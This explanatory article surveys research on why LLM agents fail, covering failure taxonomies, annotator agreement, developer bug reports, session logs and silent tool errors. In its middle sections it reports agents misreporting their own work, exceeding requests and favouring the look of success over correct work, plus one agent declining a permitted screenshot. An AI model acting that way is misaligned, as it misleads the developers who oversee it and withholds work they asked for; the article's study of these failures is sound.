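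The excess comes from runs that either repair would have saved. Suppose the old policy text offers "a credit" for opened goods, which could mean money on the card or store credit. In four runs, the model had both `issue_refund` and `issue_credit` available and picked the wrong one. Clearer text would have prevented this, and so would a program that offered only `issue_credit` for opened goods. In three other runs, the model used a cancellation tool on an order that had already arrived, an error unrelated to the policy text. In four more, it deducted a return fee that the shop had abolished, which a smaller tool set would not have prevented. In the last run, it misread an order number. The smaller tool set saves 4 + 3 runs and the corrected text saves 4 + 4. Adding the two figures counts the first four runs twice.

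The share of failures attributed to the tool set also depends on the order of repairs. If the shop narrows the tool set before correcting the text, that removes 58% of the original 12 failures. If it corrects the text first, four failures remain, and narrowing the tool set removes three of them, which is 75% of the remaining failures but 25% of the original 12. Averaging over the two orders gives the tool set 42% and the text 50%, and leaves 8% unexplained. This average, known as the Shapley value, gives shares that add up, but it only divides the credit for the four shared runs, which each had two causes.

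The sum can also fall below 100%. If the model both picks the wrong tool and deducts the old fee in every failed run, fixing only one fault prevents no failures. Each fault therefore appears to cause 0% of them, even though fixing both would prevent them all.

When causes interact, a claim like "X% of failures come from Y" can mean different things. Its meaning becomes clear when the writer states what changed, what stayed the same, and which failures were the baseline.

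The example also makes a sample of 20 look more informative than it is. If narrowing the tool set had no effect, a gap as wide as the one between 12 failures and 5 would still appear in about one in 20 such experiments, treating the two sets of runs as independent. The gap between 5 and 4 is no evidence that the policy text matters more than the tools. A real agent may also succeed at a request in one replay and fail in the next, so sorting individual runs into groups, as above, would take many repeats of each.

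### MAST and its 14 failure modes

Most published figures on why agents fail come from reading traces and counting failure labels, rather than from changing a possible cause and rerunning the agent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presented the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), and several later studies use its labels.

Six experts first read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and noted whatever went wrong without using a preset list of failure types. They continued until they found no new kinds of failure. The traces came from five frameworks. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and tester. HyperAgent repairs code, AG2 let agents solve math problems in conversation, and in a system built on AppWorld, a supervisor directed agents that each operated one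 simulated app. The researchers later added Magentic-One, a general assistant for web and file tasks, and OpenManus.

The full collection has 1,642 traces. The tasks include writing small programs, fixing bugs in existing software, mathematics up to olympiad level, multiple-choice questions and the GAIA assistant tasks. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all old by 2026 standards. Failure rates for six of the systems ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the benchmarks were too different to rank the systems.

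The table lists the 14 modes. The method diagram in the NeurIPS paper still shows the shares from an early version, so readers can see how they changed.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Early version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **37.2%** | **44.2%** |
| Disobey task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.6% | 1.5% |
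| Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes finished steps | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | Recent context disappears and the agent returns to an earlier state | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise when to stop | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **31.4%** | **32.3%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 5.5% | 2.2% |
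| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is unclear or missing | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something another agent needs | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has contributed | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 7.6% | 13.2% |
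| **Task verification** | | **31.4%** | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 13.6% | 9.1% |

An intermediate set of figures, based on 30 traces from each of the seven frameworks, attributed 41.8% of failures to system design issues, 36.9% to misalignment and 21.3% to verification. System design issues were the largest category in every set. Verification failures were level with misalignment in the first set but nine points behind in the last. Among the single modes, disobeying the task specification was the most common at first, but step repetition later overtook it, and information withholding nearly disappeared.

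A change in the sample could account for much of this. MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2 supply 83% of the 1,642 traces, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus together supply about 5%. Sampling the same frameworks in different proportions would give different shares. The percentages are also shares of labels, since they add up to 100 across the failure modes even though one run can show several. Step repetition therefore makes up 15.7% of the labels, which does not mean that it caused 15.7% of runs to fail.

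None of the traces come from a deployed product, though people sometimes quote the shares as if they did. Wrong tool choice is not one of MAST's 14 modes, so it has no share of its own. If the refund agent concluded that a customer was due store credit but called `issue_refund`, an annotator would probably record a reasoning-action mismatch. If it made the same call because it misunderstood the policy, the label might be disobeying the task specification. The lack of a separate share is therefore not evidence that wrong tool choices are rare. Experiments that vary the size of the tool set give more direct evidence of how common they are.

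A single label can leave out much of what went wrong, as in one case from AppWorld. A supervisor gave a phone agent an e-mail address and a password for logging in, but the app's documentation specified a phone number as the username. The phone agent had opened the documentation, tried the e-mail address anyway, and reported only that the credentials were invalid. After more failed logins, the task failed. Cemri and colleagues label this information withholding because the phone agent never mentioned the required format, but they note that the supervisor also failed to ask. The label also doesn't show that the phone agent chose the correct tool but passed it the wrong argument.

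The researchers did test some causes by changing them. In ChatDev, an agent in the role of product chief could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. With the underlying model unchanged, giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4%, and adding a check of the program against its overall purpose raised it by 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues take this as support for their view that many failures stem from how a system organises its agents and not from the limits of each agent. The experiments show that better organisation saves some runs, but a better model might have saved the same ones, just as either repair would have saved four runs at the shop.

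### How far people agreed on the labels

Two people who label traces at random will sometimes agree, so raw agreement makes a set of labels seem more dependable than it is. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each mark 10% of traces as step repetition and agree on 90% of all traces. By chance, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. Theirs is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than the 90% suggests.

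To develop MAST, three annotators independently labelled five traces in each round, discussed every disagreement, and then rewrote, merged or dropped definitions before the next round. They covered 15 traces, with about ten hours of discussion. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, but this measures agreement among people who had already settled the difficult cases together. On traces from Magentic-One and OpenManus, which were not used to draft the definitions, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79.

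The researchers labeled the whole collection with o1, an OpenAI model, giving it each trace along with the definitions and some examples. Against the human labels, it scored 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, which fell to 0.58 without the examples. It found 77% of the modes that the experts had marked, and 83% of the modes it marked were correct. Accuracy is higher than the other measures because most modes are absent from most traces, and every correctly labeled absence counts toward it. The published shares are based on o1's labels, so if it misses some modes more often than others, the shares are off by an unknown amount.

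### Shares depend on the work and on the model

MAST's traces come from teams of agents, but many companies run a single agent. Song and colleagues studied single agents on five kinds of work: airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. They broke each task into subtasks and defined a failure as the first subtask that went wrong, which keeps one early mistake from being labeled as several failures. For example, to change a flight, the agent must judge whether the airline's rules allow the change and then make it. Failures at these two steps look the same in the final database but need different fixes.

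Their six failure modes concern the agent's dealings with the systems around it:

- it does not find all the information it needs;
- it is mistaken about where it is, for example which folder it has open;
- it makes an error in processing a tool's output, such as a wrong ranking;
- it breaks a rule of the business, or refuses something the rules allow;
- it does not follow the user's instructions;
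- it runs out of turns or text allowance.

Two failure modes, finding information and keeping track of position, made up 30% of failures for GPT-4.1, 27% for GPT-4.1 mini and 29% for o3, so these three OpenAI models hardly differ on that measure. The workloads differ more in what they demand. Every shop task that required a customer's profile led on to the order history, whereas no subtask appeared in more than 70% of the file tasks. An agent can fail at a lookup only if its task requires one, so Song and colleagues chart the mix of failures separately for each workload and model. A single average over all five workloads would depend on how many tasks of each kind they had sampled.

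They also tested their diagnosis by changing the system around the agent but not the agent itself. Tools returned more of the relevant context, ordinary code took over ranking and rule checks, and the system combined calls that usually follow one another. On tasks the researchers had set aside, success rose by an average of 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the model.

Elsewhere the model makes a large difference. In MetaGPT, Cemri and colleagues counted 39% fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the category is named after the system's design. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite tended to give incomplete answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite empty ones, and GPT-4o-mini complete answers with false facts. A team that switches models may therefore find that its earlier list of causes no longer applies. The framework matters too. On the same programming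 tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two MAST categories, but 1.56 times as many in verification.

A category's share of failures can also change while the number of failures in it stays the same. If 40 of 100 failures involve tools and 60 involve the policy text, and the shop then eliminates 40 of the policy failures, the tools' share rises from 40% to 67% even though the tools are no worse than before.

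### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Counting a failure mode only in failed runs can make a harmless behavior look like a cause. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in cloud software, and compared successful and failed runs by three models. On average, Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5% of the true faults, Kimi-K2 28.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 12.4%.

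Step repetition, the most common failure mode in MAST, appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Investigating an outage often requires checking the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Gemini 3 Flash repeated itself less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, which suggests that it sometimes gave up too early. Someone who read only the failed traces could easily have recommended a cap on repeated calls and made the agent worse.

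Failed runs also tend to contain several failure modes at once, averaging 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Sebin and colleagues describe a cascade in the weakest model, where a small mismatch in reasoning leads the agent away from its instructions and eventually off the task. Counting the labels in such a run gives the consequences as much weight as the mistake that started them.

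The article's division of modes into fatal and recoverable is less convincing. It calls incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure and reports that the mode was 52% more prevalent in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones, but it also lists the mode as recoverable. Reasoning-action mismatch appears in both lists too. A flaw can fit both descriptions if it is common in all runs and somewhat more common in failed ones, but then its presence does little to predict whether a given run fails. Suppose half of all runs fail, and a mode appears in 60% of the failures and 40% of the successes. The mode is 1.5 times as common in failures, yet runs that show it fail only 60% of the time, against 50% for runs in general.

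Such a comparison also doesn't show whether the mode caused the failure, since a difficult fault may produce both a careless check and a wrong diagnosis. One way around this is to compare runs on the same fault. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash diagnosed 89% of ITBench scenarios correctly in at least one run but only 51% in every run. In the other 38%, the same agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Those are the traces to compare, because the difficulty of the task cannot explain the difference.

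Jha and colleagues then located where each agent lost the answer by checking whether it had come across the faulty component, examined it, identified it as the cause and included it in its report. Agents often failed to follow the links from the symptom to the component or to fetch the evidence, but they seldom ignored evidence they already had. The researchers also tested whether the order of investigation mattered by putting the paths from symptoms to root causes first, without adding information. The score for being right in the majority of runs improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. A live agent couldn't use this method because choosing the order required knowing the answer, but the experiment is much better evidence of a cause than a label count.

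The researchers' replacement agent scored about seven times as high as the standard design on a related measure. But it changed who decides what to examine next, how much the model reads at once and how it revises earlier conclusions, so it is harder to tell what caused this larger improvement than what caused the one from reordering.

### When annotators and model judges disagree

Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures, which test human agreement more rigorously than the 15 traces behind MAST's agreement score of 0.88. They reduced the scheme to four categories: breaking a task constraint, repeating or stalling, leaving a problem unresolved, and having a plan that does not match the action or its result. Three annotators with software backgrounds trained on practice cases and then labelled every run independently.

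All three annotators chose the same main category in 86% of runs. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators, was only 0.62 because some categories were much more common than others. All three picked the same step in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%. All three agreed on the complete label, which also included every secondary category and the type of step, in just 39%.

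Annotators agreed least about repetition, with a kappa of 0.37. They had to decide whether a retry was reasonable, and the study's rule was to count a retry as repetition only once the trace had established that the current plan could not work. In the £120 run, asking again after one timeout seems sensible, but the third request is debatable.

A fourth annotator then reviewed all the evidence and could overrule the other three. In 100 of the 536 runs, none of the three had proposed the final label. The three had agreed with each other on 23 of those runs, so even unanimous labels may need a second look.

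Using language models instead of people to find the cause of a failure saves time but introduces new errors. Ma and colleagues gave several models, acting as judges, the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure. The judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but differed on what had gone wrong. In one case, the system being judged replied that its tools could not determine which country a politician came from. One judge classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. If a company tracked failure modes from month to month and switched judges in between, the switch alone could look like an improvement in accuracy.

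A judge's accuracy also depends on what it receives. Judges that saw only the finished output and the correct answer had difficulty recognising timeouts and crashes, because the evidence of those failures is in the running program. In some runs, one agent found the correct answer but another kept rejecting it until time ran out. A judge that finds the correct answer in such a history may pass the run, although the user received nothing. From the conversation alone, the shop's judge too would see only three refund requests, one receipt and a satisfied customer, so it would also need the error codes, timings and payment records.

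## What studies of deployed agents and developer reports find

The failure shares in MAST come from tasks that researchers set. Evidence of why agents fail on real work has to come from other sources, such as interviews with the teams that run them, public bug reports, logs of real sessions and records of failed calls to models.

Each kind of evidence misses some failures. If the payment service changes its interface and `issue_refund` starts to return an error on every call, an engineer at the shop might report the problem in a public forum or to an interviewer. A monitor that counts failed calls to the model would not count this error, because the model answered every time. If the agent refunds a customer £4 too little and she doesn't notice, none of these sources is likely to include the mistake.

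### Teams with a working agent

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in production, and six were running a pilot. The main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. The researchers recruited participants first through their own professional contacts, then more widely. They relied on builders' accounts of each system and left direct audits to later work.

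Three reliability problems came up repeatedly in the interviews:

- Seven teams had too few tests for their agent's work, so they relied on experts to review its output while they built a test set from scratch.
- Five teams saw more wrong results as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data.
- Five teams had to connect the agent to older systems with their own security and compliance rules, which limited what it could do or where they could use it.

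Of the problems on the list, only the growth of errors with complexity happens during a run. A shortage of tests doesn't cause a wrong refund, although it can keep the shop from noticing one. The interviewers asked about architecture, evaluation and deployment in general, so the absence of wrong tool choice from the list doesn't show that the teams never encountered it.

In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had already constrained their agents by laying out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage, with automated checks on the results. Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10, and 47% said fewer than five. Interviewed teams' reasons for such limits included the complexity of the problem,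 delays and the model's unpredictable planning.

In this sample, free exploration was too rare to explain many failures. But neither figure directly measures tool selection. The refund agent, for example, finishes in four tool calls, well within a 10-step limit, yet it can call any of its tools at every step. A structured workflow may also let the model choose freely among tools within each stage. Several other limits the teams described concern permissions or approval. One agent that investigates outages can only read from the live system and write reports for engineers. Another has the same access rights as the person using it.

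The sample also includes only survivors. Pan and colleagues set out to study successful systems, so they did not count agents that companies cancelled before anyone used them. Their sample therefore can't show how often each design gets cancelled. Suppose 100 shops try to build a refund agent. Fifty let the model choose freely among tools, and 45 of those cancel the project. The other 50 fix the sequence of steps, and 10 of those cancel. A researcher who interviews the survivors meets 40 shops with a fixed sequence and five with free tool choice. The researcher would meet the same 45 shops if no others had tried and none had cancelled, but the cancellation rate for free tool choice would then be zero instead of 90%.

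The teams' accounts fit the first case somewhat better, since they said they deliberately limited autonomy to keep their agents stable. The belief of experienced developers deserves some weight, but nobody measured how the agents would have performed with more autonomy.

The sample also cannot provide a failure rate. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions, so many of them probably could not have said what share of runs failed. Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence about how developers work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

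### Bugs that developers describe in public

Developers' online requests for help give researchers many more cases than interviews do. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) collected 1,268 posts and pieces of code about bugs in agents. Three-quarters came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The rest came from GitHub, where developers share code and track bugs, and from the forums of Hugging Face, a platform for open models. Two doctoral students labeled each Stack Overflow and GitHub bug by type, root cause, effect and the part of the agent where it began. The researchers used the Hugging Face posts only to test an automatic labeler, so the shares below exclude them.

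| Root cause | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Program logic that is present but wrong | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| Missing program logic | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Wrong or missing parameter value | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Misuse of a programming interface | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| Conflicting or missing software versions | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| Limits or downtime of a library or service | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Badly written or badly assembled prompt | 6.1% | 5.6% |
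| Wrong choice or use of a component, such as a model or tool | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Wrong data format | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Other | 7.1% | 5.1% |

Almost all of these are ordinary programming mistakes. A condition that checks the wrong variable is an example of wrong logic. Version conflicts are common because the libraries for building agents change quickly. LlamaIndex, for example, released more than 140 versions in 2024.

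Tools are the second most common place for bugs to begin. On Stack Overflow, they came after the agent core, the central program that coordinates planning, memory and tools, where 57.1% of bugs began. A bug in a tool is different from an agent choosing the wrong tool, and the table's references to a wrong choice of component mean choices the developer made while building the agent. The nearest label to a selection failure is "tool ignored", meaning the agent did not call its tools. It accounts for 2.2% of effects on Stack Overflow and 0.9% on GitHub. If a model picked `issue_refund` when it should have picked `issue_credit`, and both worked, the case would probably fall under "incorrect output" along with every other kind of wrong answer. That label covers 16.6% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 14.9% of those on GitHub.

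The effects also reflect which failures people choose to report. Crashes make up 60.6% of the Stack Overflow cases, and failures that leave no record in a log make up 1.6%. In the tests of multi-agent systems by Ma and colleagues, by contrast, about 75% of failures raised no error. A crash stops the work and produces a message that the developer can paste into a post. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same share of crashes, 61.1%, in 705 reports about models that people run on their own machines, which may be because people tend to report crashes there too.

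Islam and colleagues' data describe problems in building agents better than problems in running them. A version conflict counts as one bug even if a developer fixes it long before a customer sees the agent. The number of Stack Overflow posts also peaked in 2023, when most of the current libraries were new.

### Failures in papers and on GitHub

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives a closer view of what happens while an agent runs. It compares 397 failures described in academic papers with 1,196 described on GitHub. The paper counts failure episodes, each a single fault with its symptom and context. One GitHub discussion can contain several, and the 1,196 came from 467 discussions and proposed code changes in 229 projects.

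The table shows the types with some of the largest differences between the two collections.

| Type of failure | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External interface or tool fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Agent mishandles a constraint | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Input has the wrong format | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe code execution | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
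| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |

The two tool categories account for 41% of the GitHub episodes and less than 6% of those in papers. They need different repairs, even when the symptom is the same. Li and colleagues classify a failed call to `issue_refund` as an external failure if the payment service is down, and as tool misuse if the model invented an order number. In a small sample of 17 episodes where the researchers could see the fix, developers had repaired all ten external faults outside the agent. Of the seven faults in agents' behavior, developers had repaired four within the agent and three through settings, the framework or documentation.

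The share of wrong tool choices within the 14.9% is unknown, because tool misuse also includes calls to the right tool with the wrong arguments, as in the example of the invented order number. Narrowing the tool set would not prevent that error.

Of the 1,189 GitHub episodes that the researchers could place, 771 (nearly two-thirds) occurred while the agent was carrying out actions and revising its work. In 61% of those 771, the main fault lay outside the agent. MAST has few labels for such faults. In Li and colleagues' mapping, 63% of the GitHub episodes belong to types that MAST lacks.

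The reason papers and GitHub differ so much is less clear. The work itself may explain part of it, since a simulated shop's payment service doesn't change its interface without warning, as a real one might. Reporting habits may matter as much, because a broken connection produces an error message, while a poor plan may produce only a disappointing result that nobody writes up. The search terms, which included "error", "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash", could also have influenced the mix. The difference held in several checks, including leaving out the ten largest projects and restricting the papers to 22 empirical studies of language-model agents. None of these checks can separate which failures happen from which ones people report, and Li and colleagues warn against reading their shares as estimates of how common each failure is.

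The labels are reasonably dependable but not exact. When a second person independently labeled 150 of the GitHub episodes, kappa agreement was 0.71 on whether the agent or its surroundings were responsible and 0.65 on the type of failure. The GitHub search ended in August 2025.

Bug reports about finished products give a similar impression. For *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) read more than 3,800 public reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The most common symptoms were API errors (18.3%), terminal problems (14%) and failed commands (12.7%). An API error could result from an expired password, an overloaded service or a malformed request, so these figures don't show what caused the failures.

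*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) identifies other causes. It combines a different selection of GitHub reports, covering 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents, with evidence from 185 research papers. The most consequential failures happened during ordinary tasks, not attacks. They arose from misaligned instruction following, poor awareness of the environment and a tendency to prioritize looking successful over doing the work correctly.

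### What users object to

GitHub issue lists include only faults that somebody thought worth reporting. Session logs also capture cases where the software works as designed but the agent does the wrong thing and the user objects.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to search each log for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

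An episode can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

- The agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated (38.3%).
- It misread what the developer wanted (27.0%).
- It reported its own work inaccurately (22.6%).
- It wrote faulty code (17.8%).
- It misdiagnosed the project or the state of the system (11.6%).
- It went beyond the request on its own initiative (10.2%).
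- It issued a malformed command or tool call (2.9%).

In one episode, a developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In another, the developer asked for pagination, and the agent built infinite scrolling instead of the numbered pages the developer wanted. That request was ambiguous, and Tang and colleagues trace 44% of the misreadings to instructions that left out something important. They attribute 74% of broken constraints to a failure to follow instructions, but this explanation nearly restates the problem.

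Their labels for causes are also less certain than those for symptoms. The two experts agreed on the cause in 65% of 100 sampled episodes, and the model that labeled the full set matched their final answer in 72%.

Agents do choose the wrong tool, but this again has no category of its own. One agent declined to take a screenshot although it had Playwright, a browser tool that can take them. Tang and colleagues count this as a case of the agent's default behavior overriding the developer's preference.

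The method finds only failures that someone objects to in writing, so it misses cases where a developer silently deletes the agent's code and rewrites it. It also misses mistakes that the agent repairs before anybody complains, which may be why malformed tool calls are so rare in the list. Developers see the code as it appears, but when nobody is watching, a failure can last for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents this in a production system.

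### Failed calls to the model

An agent also depends on the service that runs its model. If that service fails after `issue_refund` has returned a receipt, the customer gets her money but not the closing message. If the program then restarts the run from the beginning, it may refund her twice.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) draws on records from more than a thousand companies that use Datadog to monitor their AI applications. These applications include both agents and simpler programs that call a model, and the report measures errors per call. In February 2026, 5% of calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors occurred because the caller had exceeded a rate limit, the most use a provider allows in a given period. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and rate limits caused almost a third of those errors, or nearly 8.4 million.

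Multiplying the overall error rate by the share due to rate limits shows that rate-limit errors fell from about 3% of all calls in February to about 0.7% a month later. All other errors fell from 2% to about 1.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer rate-limit errors, which no longer made up the majority. Datadog's (2026) press release of 21 April nevertheless led with the higher February figures, a failure rate of around 5% with nearly 60% of failures attributed to capacity limits.

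Datadog sells monitoring software, and its report recommends that companies collect more of the data that such software records. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the conclusion that capacity is the main way AI applications fail, though not to dismiss the counts, which come from status codes. The records also cover only calls that returned an error, so they miss failures such as a model confidently approving the wrong refund. Datadog acknowledges that its customers are not a representative sample of companies.

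Retrying a failed call can save the run, but when many agents hit the same limit and retry at once, they add to the load that caused the errors and can turn a brief shortage into a lasting one. Datadog recommends queues, longer waits between attempts and a cap on the number of calls in a loop.

Microsoft engineers have described similar trouble from the provider's side. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a company service that runs AI models. These incidents were serious disruptions of the service, not harm that an agent caused. The inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its output, was responsible for about 60%. Infrastructure problems such as faulty machines accounted for 20%, model configuration for 16%, and operational problems such as badly set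 alerts for 4%. Timeouts made up 40% of the engine incidents and exhausted resources 29%.

Only five of the 156 incidents, about 3%, involved the error code for exceeded rate limits, while rate limits caused 60% of the errors in Datadog's February data. These findings are compatible because a provider that rejects calls from a customer over quota is enforcing its own rules, so its engineers have little reason to declare a severe incident. The units also differ, since one outage can produce thousands of failed calls. Companies need data like Datadog's to estimate how often their agents hit a limit and data like Microsoft's to understand why their provider goes down.

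About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, the address to which a program sends its requests, so a shop's program with a second endpoint might have kept working. In May, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 49 hours to resolve. Automatic alerts detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them.

The study by Ranganathan and colleagues is limited because they assigned each incident only one cause, choosing the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary when several contributed. They also left out less severe incidents, and the service ran vision and speech models as well as language models. They did not study agents, so the 60% is a share of service disruptions and does not show what share of agent failures begins in an inference engine.

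### How far the sources agree

| Source | Unit | Most common causes or problems | Missing from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed system, as its builders describe it | Too few tests, errors on complex tasks, difficult connections to older systems | Cancelled projects and failure rates |
| Islam and colleagues | Bug in an agent's code | Wrong program logic, wrong settings, version conflicts, misuse of interfaces | Wrong choices by a model in a working program |
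| Li and colleagues | Failure episode on GitHub or in a paper | On GitHub, failed external tools and misused tools | Failures that nobody writes up |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bug report about a coding product | Interface errors, terminal problems, failed commands (symptoms) | Causes behind the symptoms, and unreported failures |
| Tang and colleagues | Episode in which a developer objects | Broken constraints, misread intentions, inaccurate reports | Failures that the developer misses or fixes silently |
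| Datadog | Call to a model | Rate limits, especially in February 2026 | Wrong answers, and whether the run recovered |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Severe disruption of a model service | Timeouts and exhausted resources in the inference engine | Everything the agent does with the model's output |

The most consistent finding across the sources is that a large share of the problems come from outside the model. Developers have to connect agents to services that fail, libraries that change and older systems with their own rules. Li and colleagues attribute 47.5% of their GitHub episodes mainly to such outside conditions. The interviewed teams, the coding-product reports and the two sets of service records also describe problems of this kind.

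That agreement is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Islam, Li, Zhang and their colleagues all rely at least partly on GitHub, where a broken connection is much easier to report than a bad decision. Datadog and Microsoft recorded disruptions to a service, so they had little chance of finding other kinds of failure. In the session logs, which come from a different kind of observation, broken constraints and misread intentions rank first.

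The reported share of tool problems depends heavily on a study's method. Misused tools account for 14.9% of Li and colleagues' GitHub episodes, while malformed commands and tool calls appear in 2.9% of Tang and colleagues'. The categories only partly overlap, and the two studies record problems at different moments. A developer may file a report when a tool call fails repeatedly, but she has no reason to complain to an agent that gets the command right on its second attempt.

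None of the seven sources reports how often a model picked the wrong tool when the right one was available, and none gives a failure rate per run. Companies' own traces contain much of this missing information. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes software from the company Rival that groups millions of recorded steps, so engineers can find a step that thousands of runs repeat needlessly or an agent that exceeds its task unnoticed. With such software and a random sample of runs, a company could count the wrong picks. It would still have to change the tool set and rerun the tasks to learn how many of those runs would have succeeded with the right tool.

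## Tool errors that the agent reports as success

Bug reports, session logs and interviews record a failure only after somebody has noticed it. A silent failure raises no usable alarm, often because the agent reports success. The £120 refund and the rival shop's outdated policy page were both silent failures. Many silent failures begin when a tool returns an error page, old data or part of a result without marking it as an error.

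### From a bad result to a plausible answer

Suppose a customer writes that the mugs in her order arrived smashed and asks for her money back. She bought six at £8 each.

1. The model requests `find_order`. The order service is overloaded and cuts off its reply after three mugs, but the reply still carries the status "ok".
2. The program adds the reply to the model's context. Nothing in the text indicates that half the order is missing.
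3. The model adds up the three mugs and requests a refund of £24. Its arithmetic is correct.
4. `issue_refund` pays £24 and returns a genuine receipt.
5. The model writes that the shop has refunded the whole order, and the run ends normally with an empty error log.

Error pages and old documents can have the same effect, because they also reach the model as text and the model produces output that fits it. If a reply carries an error status, the model will usually try again or tell the customer that something went wrong. But if "service unavailable" appears in the field that normally holds the returns policy, the model may tell the customer that the shop has stopped accepting returns.

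### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* documents failures of this kind in a personal assistant that its author, Wei Wu, has run since March 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, uses models from eight providers, and sends replies and digests through WhatsApp and Discord. The study covers 22 incidents over eight weeks, from April to early June, in which the system failed for a time while every automatic indicator stayed green.

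| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves differently from what the developer assumed | 1, plus six smaller events | An old command shell disabled a monitoring script's own alarm |
| The design rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| A layer of software hides an error or removes its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner as "502: Bad Gateway" |
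| An error turns into false content | 4 | An error page became an industry analysis |
| Somebody skips an operating step, or a diagnostic tool is blind | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

The industry analysis came from a nightly job that looked for themes in about 290 notes. One model summarised the notes in batches, and a second step combined the summaries. An invalid character in some scraped text broke a request, and the service returned an error. The job's logging function wrote the error to the channel that carried the data, so the program stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as though it were a finding from the notes. The model in the second step then had to find connections among error messages. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist, and the assistant sent this to Wu as a routine digest.

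The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel. The invalid character triggered the failure, but something else would have triggered it eventually. The shared channel made the failure worse, and Wu could remove it permanently.

A model invented the false content in only three of the 22 incidents. In the fourth incident of that class, a model call failed and ordinary code filled the weekly review with leftover headings, then recorded that the model had run. Most of the other incidents were software or operating faults that a better model would probably not have prevented.

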